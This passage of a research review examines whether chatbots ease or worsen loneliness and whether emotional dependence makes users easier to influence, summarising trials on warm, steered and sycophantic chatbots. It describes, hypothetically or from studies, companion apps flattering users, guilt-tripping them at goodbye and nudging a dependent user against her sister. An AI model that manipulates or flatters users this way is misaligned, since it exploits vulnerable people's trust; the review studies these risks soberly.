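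De Freitas and colleagues then ran a one-week study in which 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and 362 others only answered questions about loneliness. Over the week, the chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. Loneliness also fell over the course of the week in both groups, by 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 in the other. So the conversations brought some relief, but there is no sign that it accumulated.

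### Trials lasting weeks

In a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks on one of three daily tasks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media, scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups.

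Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Li attributes the lack of a lasting benefit to students being unable to give anything back, and they did express far less empathy to Sam than to each other. Human partners also had practical advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end. She also notes that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. The result may not apply to people who have no fellow students to text, such as housebound pensioners.

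Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial comparing Replika with word games also found no significant effect on loneliness. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a much larger French experiment, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The conversations increased both loneliness and depressed mood, and reduced life satisfaction. People who had them also ate more dinners alone, so they became more socially isolated.

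*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants. With so many people, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. Fréget and colleagues calculated in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. They also committed to the comparison that matters most for lonely users, between people who were lonelier at the start and everyone else.

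The plan lists two ways the conversations might do harm. People might ruminate, going over their problems without solving them, or they might talk to the AI instead of seeing friends. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second explanation, but they also fit the first, since someone who has spent the evening dwelling on a grievance may not feel like going out. It is hard to attribute the harm to the AI alone, because the comparison group had no daily task. Writing about personal troubles every day for a month might lower people's spirits even without an AI, and a journal group like Li's would have shown whether it did.

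There is some evidence that chatbots help very lonely people over longer periods. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a study of severely lonely Chinese students, who were less lonely after one, three and five months of talking to Replika. Part of the fall would probably have happened without Replika, because groups chosen for extreme scores usually move back towards the average, as some people were going through an unusually bad time when they joined. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the loneliest people would be affected in the same way as the average French adult.

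### Two weeks without AI

Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day, and blocked access with a browser extension. Few participants were looking for company from AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 per cent of them.

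Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If UCLA scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, that is one point on a scale from 20 to 80. The two-week group also saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally get from an AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. About 42 per cent described their social lives as better, and a similar share noticed little or no change.

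These results suggest that an assistant can make people slightly lonelier even if they never confide in it, because asking someone for help with small things is also a chance to talk. But Zhao and colleagues did not find that the heaviest users benefited most from the break, as would be expected if AI replaced time with other people. They did find larger effects among people who had had accounts longer.

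Participants knew how long they had to give up AI, so those who expected the break to help may have reported less loneliness for that reason. In the one-day group, 26 per cent dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the others, perhaps because the one-day bonus was about $6 and the others' was $80. Correcting for the uneven dropout gave similar estimates. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the groups among participants who shared their usage records. The break may have left people with new social habits, or they may only have believed that it had helped.

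### Companionship, disclosure and human company

The effects of using a chatbot may depend on why people use it. In the Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used it just as intensively (by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale). The gap was wider among those who disclosed more to the chatbots, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and better well-being. The wider gap appeared when the researchers relied on users' stated main reason for using the app, but not when they classified users' own descriptions of the relationship.

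These findings don't show that confiding in a chatbot does harm, because unhappy people may look for company and have more painful things to tell. In the chat records that participants donated, emotional distress came up in 60.8 per cent of the highly personal conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18 per cent, which is consistent with this explanation. The well-being measure also includes questions about loneliness, support and belonging, so it partly measures the condition that might lead people to seek companionship.

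People with small networks had lower well-being in the survey, but the link between companionship use and well-being was much the same for people with small and large networks. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that companionship from a chatbot helps people with few friends, or the idea that it harms them most. Stanford University (2026) reported that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being, but in the paper's regression, more intense use went with higher well-being. The coefficient was 0.25 for people with networks of average size, 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller, and 0.14 for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger.

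In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, and disclosed more to them. This is evidence that use can deepen whatever first prompted it. People who were more engaged at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with others only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced that time or people who already had less company turned to chatbots. The link to well-being through reduced contact was also weak, with one standard deviation more use associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants took the second survey.

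*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. It compared Replika users' posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community, and matched these users with people who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to the comparison groups. However, people may have used Replika before they first posted about it, and some might have joined the community because their lives had just got worse.

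A chatbot could also make people lonelier without taking time away from their friends. Loneliness depends partly on how much connection people want, so it can grow if their expectations rise. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans that tested something close to this. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with one of three versions of an AI. One affirmed whatever the user thought, another gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the third challenged the user.

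People who talked to the affirming version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with others as before, but felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them. They also reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice. This is the closest any of this research comes to measuring influence, though intentions are weaker evidence than actions. Because the comparison was with a neutral AI, the difference in satisfaction reflects the effect of flattery, not the effect of using AI at all. The study also measured satisfaction rather than loneliness itself.

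### Why the results differ

The main experiments on loneliness look less contradictory side by side.

| Experiment | Length | Comparison | Loneliness with more AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Doing nothing | Lower straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Answering questions only | Lower straight after conversations |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Journal | No significant difference |
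| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Texting a student | Smaller reduction |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI | Higher |

Researchers find benefits when they ask people how they feel just after talking to a chatbot. A chat can lift someone's mood for an hour without changing how they feel for the rest of the week, and the UCLA Loneliness Scale mostly measures longer-lasting feelings. The effect on a lonely user also depends on what they would otherwise have done, since a chatbot helps more than being alone but less than talking to another person.

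Sample size explains much of the remaining disagreement. With about 100 students in each group, Li and colleagues could reliably detect only an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. Guingrich and Graziano had even smaller groups. If chatbots raise loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the difference Zhao and colleagues found, both trials would usually miss it. Their results are therefore compatible with either a small harm or a small benefit.

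The two experiments that found harm both linked more AI use to more loneliness and less company, though they differed in almost every other respect. One added personal conversations, while the other removed mostly practical ones. Their agreement makes a small average harm more likely than not. The four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), with 981 participants, found that people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier, but their loneliness could be either a cause or a result of the heavier use.

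### How far the loop could go

Small effects in both directions do not add up to a runaway spiral. Take the two equations again, and measure loneliness and use in standard deviations. Suppose that 0.7 of each carries over from one survey to the next (a = c = 0.7), and that each adds 0.05 to the other (b = d = 0.05). Now suppose that something lasting happens, such as a bereavement, that would eventually raise a person's loneliness by one standard deviation if chatbots had no effect. The feedback multiplies that rise by:

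1 ÷ (1 − b × d ÷ ((1 − a) × (1 − c)))

This comes to about 1.03, so the loop adds 3 per cent to the person's loneliness. Their chatbot use settles about 0.17 standard deviations higher. If b and d were both 0.1, the loop would add about 12 per cent. Both would have to reach 0.3 before loneliness and use grew without limit, and Folk describes the effects as small, which doesn't suggest values that high. The feedback could still be much stronger than average for some people, particularly those with few others to turn to.

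A rise of 0.17 standard deviations in use would also add only modestly to a chatbot's influence. The earlier example assumed that lonely users have ten conversations a month and other users four, but none of these studies shows so wide a gap. The kind of conversation may matter more than the number. In Velez and colleagues' trial of hidden persuasion, the chatbot seldom made its arguments because few conversations gave it an opening. People who confide in a chatbot about their marriage, health or money provide many more openings than people who ask it for recipes, and the Character.AI survey suggests that isolated users are more inclined to confide.

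## How emotional dependence could give a chatbot influence

People who regularly confide in a chatbot may come to depend on it. This dependence could make them easier to influence, although it does not change their beliefs by itself. A user who fears losing a chatbot has a reason to please it, return to it and accept what it says, much as someone who fears losing a friend may stop arguing with them.

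Suppose a woman has talked to a companion app every evening since her divorce and sleeps badly when she misses a conversation. The app starts to suggest that her sister is bad for her. She thinks this is unfair, but arguing would spoil the part of the day she most looks forward to, so she doesn't object. A month later, she has read the suggestion a dozen times without challenging it, and she calls her sister less often.

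Several things have to be true for this to happen, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's behaviour can make users more attached to it | A large randomised trial |
| Attached users want to come back | The same trial, mostly from stated intentions |
| Users who fear losing a chatbot avoid contradicting it | No direct test in the main studies |
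| They accept more of what it says | One broad questionnaire measure |
| Lonely users become more dependent than others | A trial and a survey, with weak results |

The untested step, from depending on a chatbot to adopting its views, is also the least convincing. Teenagers depend on their parents but often ignore their advice. Users are also unlikely to lose a polite chatbot by disagreeing with it. The company that runs the chatbot is a more realistic threat, because it can close the service, raise the price or change how the character behaves. Users of the companion app Soulmate grieved when it shut down in 2023. Fear of loss may therefore affect what users will pay or tolerate more than it affects what they believe.

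### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The best evidence on the early steps comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user.

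All five versions ran on the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. The researchers trained an additional list of numbers, a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then added the vector to the activations at one of the model's layers:

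new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model's behavior is. At 1 the behavior is strongly relationship-seeking, at −1 it is relationship-avoiding, and at 0 it is unchanged. The other two versions used 0.5 and −0.5.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

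The researchers also randomly assigned half the people to discuss their health, career or relationships and half to debate British policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered further questions about a month later.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
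| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |
| Helpfulness of the chatbot | +0.2 (not significant) |

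The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the chatbot's behaviour caused these differences. A survey of existing users could not have established that. The comparison was with a deliberately cold chatbot, though, so making an ordinary assistant warmer would probably have a smaller effect.

Attachment, the wish for future companionship and the sense of the chatbot as a friend all peaked at a λ of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people find extreme warmth from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, so commercial models were already moving towards the setting that produced the most attachment. These findings matter beyond companion apps because a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional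 support in the previous year, and most of them had used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

In separate tests, the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5, a wider range than the trial used. Some of the attachment might therefore come from the chatbot's agreement rather than its warmth. This matters for influence because a chatbot that mostly agrees with its users strengthens the opinions they already have and gives them few occasions to defer to it.

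The results on consciousness complicate the chain from loneliness to influence, in which people see a mind in a chatbot before they become attached to it. In the trial, a month with a warm chatbot increased both attachment and how much people saw a mind in AI. The trial did not test whether either led to the other, but it shows that seeing a mind in a chatbot can result from using one, as well as being a trait people bring to it. The 11-point difference was in how conscious AI assistants seemed, and the effect on what people believed was less than half as large.

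Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable benefit for psychosocial health. The warm and cold groups finished with the same average emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which combined loneliness and contact with friends and family, differed by a nonsignificant 0.04 standard deviations. The confidence intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects.

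### Wanting it more and liking it less

People usually want what they enjoy, but research on drugs and gambling has found that people can keep seeking an experience that gives them less and less pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern with chatbots. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot after each session, and wanting by how sad people were, at the end of each week, that the conversations were over.

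In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as the warm versions lost their novelty and people gradually warmed to the cold ones. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions.

The researchers then fitted a line to each person's ratings over the month and sorted people by whether liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23.0 per cent of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile. It was more common with the warm versions, with one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25 per cent of the warm group and 21 per cent of the cold group had the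 profile. There was one extra case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of policy debates with a cold one, or roughly 27 per cent against 18 per cent.

The profile is a much weaker sign of dependence than its name suggests. It depends only on whether each line rises or falls, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone who can no longer sleep without the chatbot. About a fifth of the people who talked to a cold and formal chatbot also had the profile. Average trends account for some of the difference between the groups, because engagement with the warm versions started high and fell, while engagement with the cold ones rose.

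The general rise in sadness is poor evidence of a growing need for the chatbot. Most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a regular source of income, since the study paid £12 an hour. The study's ending cannot explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, because everyone faced it. The intention to seek AI companionship, a better measure of wanting, was 5.8 points higher after a month with a warm chatbot, whereas a single session with one made no significant difference a month later.

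### Saying goodbye

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues also told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they reported far more sadness about the end of the conversations than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9).

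Some of these goodbyes were probably good manners, since many people also say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that about 28 per cent of the single-session group said goodbye, even though they had just met the chatbot. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, and those who kept coming back for a month may have liked the chatbot more to begin with.

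The chatbot's warmth had no overall effect on whether people said goodbye. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version, but it was also raised for the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Perhaps they had hoped for some warmth at the end.

The chatbot in this trial did not try to stop anyone from leaving, but a commercial companion app could. It might respond to a goodbye by claiming that it will be lonely or hinting at a secret it hasn't shared. Liu and colleagues advise developers to avoid messages that make users feel guilty, demand exclusivity or imply that the AI needs them. Such messages would use the user's attachment to prolong the conversation, which would give the chatbot more chances to persuade them.

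In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. A chatbot that makes someone feel guilty for leaving might keep them in the app a little longer but make them trust it less.

It is hard to predict whether such messages would affect lonely users more. They may have nobody else to talk to that evening and so lose more by leaving. But people with nobody waiting for them also have less reason to leave, so they would stay longer on average even if the message had no effect. Separating these two explanations would require an experiment that measured loneliness beforehand, randomised the reply to a goodbye, and recorded both how long people stayed and whether they later took the app's advice.

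### Attachment, addiction or habit

Researchers describe these bonds in terms borrowed from human relationships and drug use, such as attachment and addiction, which have different implications for influence. In psychology, attachment is a bond with a particular person, whom one turns to for comfort and misses when they are away. A user attached to a chatbot in this sense might care about its approval and hesitate to contradict it. Addiction implies a loss of control over use, which would bring the user back repeatedly but would not give them a reason to believe the chatbot's answers.

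Kirk and colleagues use the word "attachment" and took their questions from research on human relationships, but their results only partly fit the word. People reported sadness at parting, yet they felt less understood as the weeks passed (by 1.7 points a week), and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. In bonds between people, feeling understood usually grows over time. The question about future intentions also asked about AI companionship in general, so a high rating could reflect a liking for this kind of company more than a bond with one particular chatbot.

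The comparison with addiction is even looser. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, summarizing a talk by Gausen (2025), refers to "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute, which was also involved in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But Kirk and colleagues point out two differences from addiction. A larger dose of a drug usually produces more dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than the moderately warm one. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite harm, but the average participant in their trial was not clearly harmed. They think it more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities, as heavy smartphone use can. They add that the trial studied the general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest worse outcomes for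 some vulnerable users.

Liu and colleagues first called their outcome "pathological emotional dependency" but renamed it "problematic emotional dependence", explaining that their questionnaire has no clinical threshold and cannot diagnose anything. The new term is more defensible. Someone who has failed to cut down on using an app, or who becomes anxious when it is unavailable, has a problem worth studying whether or not it meets the definition of an addiction.

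### From dependence to taking advice

Gausen treats relationship-seeking as one of three capabilities through which AI can influence people, alongside deception and persuasion. Including relationship-seeking makes sense if a bond leads people to accept what a chatbot tells them, but the evidence for that is limited.

The reliance measure in Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to measuring deference. It averaged two ratings, how much people wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100, a barely significant result (p = 0.042). Reliance rose even though people did not find the warm versions more helpful. They may have relied on the chatbot slightly more for reasons other than its usefulness, as the argument about dependence predicts.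 But the combined measure does not isolate deference, or even show whether people acted on more advice or only wished for more conversation.

The topic had a much larger effect. People who talked about their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since a debate about railways gives people little advice to act on. This doesn't explain the growth as easily, because policy debates were no more practical in the first week than in the fourth. People in the emotional group also became more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, which may have given the chatbot more to advise them on.

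The same trial included direct tests of influence. Every week, participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers recorded whether these conversations changed people's judgements and decisions, but left the results for a separate paper. Those data could show whether people who had grown more attached to the chatbot were also easier to persuade. The policy debates could also be used to test this, because the chatbot always argued for the proposal and participants rated their support before and after.

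Oleksa, in a student thesis at Leiden University, tested a nearby question with 108 people. Participants considered four moral dilemmas, received advice from an AI and could then discuss it with a chatbot. For some of them the chatbot expressed care and concern, for others it presented the dilemma as something they were working through together, and for the rest it was neutral. The outcome was a standard measure called weight of advice:

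weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

The weight measures how far people moved toward the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. Somebody who first rates an action 30 out of 100, is advised to rate it 70 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. Neither kind of friendliness significantly increased the weight. However, with about 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation or larger between two groups. It also tested friendliness rather than dependence, since four dilemmas are too few for anyone to come to need a chatbot.

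A better test would follow chatbot users until some became dependent, then have the chatbot give all of them advice plainly worse than what they could work out alone. If dependent users followed the bad advice more often than equally heavy users who were not dependent, dependence would be a source of influence separate from time spent with the chatbot.

### Who becomes dependent

Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness before the trial with an eight-item version of the UCLA scale, but their main paper does not report effects separately for lonelier participants. Even in a trial this large, a difference between lonelier participants and the rest would be hard to detect. The effect on the intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 8.5. Based on that interval, a comparison of the loneliest sixth of participants with everyone else would have an 80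 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the effect were about 10 points larger in the lonely group.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab provides more direct evidence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned them a text or voice version and a type of conversation to have, then examined which traits predicted emotional dependence at the end.

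Loneliness at the start of the trial did not predict emotional dependence (coefficient 0.03, standard error 0.03, 95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.09). People who had used companion apps before the trial did become more dependent, as did people who showed early signs of dependence, though the latter finding mostly shows that dependence persists. The analysis held early dependence constant, which limits the result for loneliness. If lonely people became dependent in the first few days and stayed that way, most of the difference between them and other people would be counted as early dependence and left out of the estimate for loneliness.

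In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Dependence might have led them to trust it, but the researchers measured trust at the end of the trial, so trust might equally have led them to depend on it. Something else might also have increased both.

The companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, links loneliness at the start of the same trial to worse well-being outcomes. Those outcomes include loneliness itself as well as dependence, and people who are lonely one month tend to be lonely the next. The two papers' findings seem to differ, but they are compatible if lonely people finished the trial in a worse state without having become more dependent on ChatGPT.

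Phang and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in ChatGPT conversations. Most of the users they sampled had neutral or practical conversations, but a small group of very heavy users had conversations that often contained emotional cues. Use in the top tenth was associated with signs of dependence and less reported socialising. If serious dependence is concentrated among a few heavy users, Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of about a thousand ordinary people would have included hardly any of them. Its result is therefore better evidence about how dependence begins in the general population than about who is most at risk of severe dependence.

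### Whether loneliness strengthens dependence

Loneliness could also make the same satisfying conversations produce more dependence in lonely people than in others. People without close friends may find it harder to replace a chatbot that makes them feel accepted. The most direct test of this idea is Liu and colleagues' survey, in which need satisfaction and dependence were more closely linked among lonelier users.

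The study's measure of dependence has six statements. Four describe failed attempts to cut down, irritation or anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable, difficulty controlling use that the person knows is excessive, and choosing the chatbot over real people. The fifth describes increasingly needing the chatbot in order to stay emotionally stable. The sixth, "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person", is not really about dependence. It is also very close to statements in the study's measure of human-likeness, such as one about the companion understanding subtle meanings, so part of the strong association between human-likeness and dependence comes from asking nearly the same thing twice.

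The share of the variation in dependence that this interaction explains follows from two published figures, an effect size (f²) of 0.012 for the interaction and the 38.9 per cent of variation that the whole model explains (R²):

share explained by the interaction = f² × (1 − R²) = 0.012 × (1 − 0.389) ≈ 0.007

That is about 0.7 per cent. Suppose a chatbot satisfies two users' needs one standard deviation more than average, and one user has average loneliness while the other is one standard deviation lonelier. The model predicts that the lonelier user will be about 0.10 standard deviations more dependent. A difference of that size would be hard to notice in any individual, though it could still matter across millions of users.

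It also depends heavily on which product people used.

| Most-used product | Users | Interaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | 114 | 0.173 | 0.039 to 0.307 |
| Zhumengdao | 134 | 0.102 | −0.036 to 0.240 |
| Xingye | 144 | −0.048 | −0.178 to 0.082 |
| Replika | 96 | 0.104 | −0.066 to 0.274 |
| Character.AI | 95 | −0.085 | −0.265 to 0.096 |
| Other products | 83 | 0.373 | 0.192 to 0.553 |

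The largest estimate by far comes from 83 people who mostly used something other than the five named apps. Weighted by group size, they contribute about as much to the overall result as the other 583 people combined. Liu and colleagues directly tested the difference between the named apps and the other products and found it significant (p = 0.001). The confidence interval for the named apps alone, from −0.007 to 0.121, includes both zero and the overall estimate of 0.086, so it leaves open whether loneliness makes a difference for the products the theory is about.

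The study's title, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, claims more than the data show. "Amplifies" suggests a cause, but people answered all the questions at the same time, and dependence on a chatbot might make its conversations feel more satisfying. "Risk" suggests a known danger, but the outcome is a score with no threshold for harm. Liu and colleagues are more careful in parts of the paper, where they call the moderation "platform-contingent" and say that it needs replication, but elsewhere they write that loneliness "intensifies this process". There is also some uncertainty in how they measured loneliness, because the questions were about "how often" people feel a certain way but the answers ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which respondents may have interpreted in different ways.

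Loneliness had almost no direct association with dependence once the model accounted for human-likeness and need satisfaction (0.016, p = 0.63). Before those adjustments, lonelier users were somewhat more dependent (a correlation of 0.19) and reported that the chatbot satisfied their needs better (0.34). Loneliness could still contribute to dependence if it leads people to find a chatbot more satisfying and that satisfaction leads to dependence. Need satisfaction would then be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of loneliness's effect. The survey is compatible with this path but cannot establish it, since people who joined online communities for companion apps may differ from other lonely people in how much they enjoy the apps.

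Liu and colleagues found practically the same interaction (0.084) when they replaced loneliness with attachment anxiety, so the moderation is not specific to loneliness. The two traits overlap considerably, however, so the result for one could reflect the other, and the researchers did not report a model that included both. A person with plenty of friends who constantly worries that they will leave might be as likely to become dependent on a chatbot as a person with no friends.

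## Loneliness compared with other vulnerabilities

Lonely people are, on average, more depressed than others, score higher on neuroticism (a lasting tendency to worry and feel low) and have fewer people around them. Any of these, rather than loneliness itself, could make somebody vulnerable to a chatbot, and so could youth, proneness to delusions or heavy use of AI. In the survey of 666 Chinese users, Liu and colleagues got practically the same result with attachment anxiety as with loneliness, so loneliness may be a proxy for something else.

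### When another trait does the work

Suppose that depression makes people more likely to follow a chatbot's bad advice and that loneliness has no effect. One in five depressed users follows the advice, compared with one in 20 other users. Suppose also that half of lonely users are depressed, compared with a tenth of users who aren't lonely.

| Share who follow bad advice | Depressed | Not depressed | All |
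|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Other users | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |

Lonely users follow the bad advice almost twice as often as others because depression, which accompanies loneliness, makes them more likely to follow it. Loneliness has no effect of its own, so the association is due to confounding. A company could still use loneliness as a warning sign to find vulnerable users, but a charity that reduced their loneliness without reducing their depression would not protect them from bad advice.

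Researchers usually deal with confounding by comparing lonely people with less lonely people who are equally depressed. But if loneliness affects susceptibility partly by causing depression, this comparison leaves out part of loneliness's effect.

### Depression among students

*Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,379 Chinese students about depression, loneliness and chatbots. Depression and loneliness correlated at 0.66, so most of the lonelier students were also more depressed. Perceiving chatbots as having a mind correlated at 0.24 with depression but only 0.10 with loneliness.

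A partial correlation estimates how loneliness and mind attribution would correlate among equally depressed students:

partial correlation = (r_LM − r_LD × r_DM) ÷ √((1 − r_LD²) × (1 − r_DM²))

Here r_LM is the correlation between loneliness and mind attribution, r_LD is that between loneliness and depression, and r_DM is that between depression and mind attribution. The result is about −0.08, which means that among students with the same level of depression, the lonelier ones saw slightly less mind in chatbots. Lonelier students saw slightly more mind overall only because they were more depressed. Depression could also explain part of the correlation of 0.19 that Liu and colleagues found between loneliness and perceived human-likeness.

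Using chatbots for company correlated 0.19 with loneliness and 0.17 with depression. By the same formula, the correlation with loneliness falls to about 0.10 among equally depressed students, and the one with depression falls to 0.06 among equally lonely students. Depression may therefore explain why lonely students see a mind in chatbots, but it doesn't fully explain why they use them for company.

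Lai and colleagues treat loneliness as one way that depression leads to using chatbots for companionship, and attribute half of the association between depression and companionship use to it. This pathway was strongest among students who saw little mind in chatbots and absent among those who saw a lot, which fits poorly with the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots because they see a mind in them.

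The researchers mostly treat mind attribution as influencing whether students use chatbots for company, but they warn that the influence could also run the other way. Lonely or depressed students may attribute a mind to a chatbot to make its company more satisfying. The researchers asked all the questions at one time, so they cannot tell which came first.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, apparently because unhappy adolescents wanted to escape their problems, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This makes anxiety and depression serious alternatives to loneliness as causes of dependence.

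The other possible vulnerabilities are harder to rank. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and found that loneliness, social anxiety, depression, low self-esteem and insecure attachment are all associated with heavier engagement with chatbots or higher dependence scores. Yan judged that none of the 22 studies that tested such relationships or described users' experiences gave strong evidence of cause.

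### Adolescents and a warmer chatbot

Adolescents might be vulnerable because of their age, whether or not they are lonely. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15. Each child read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, a relational chatbot tells the student that it cares and is always there to listen. In the other, a transparent chatbot keeps to general information and says that AI has no feelings. Both chatbots encourage the student to talk to the group.

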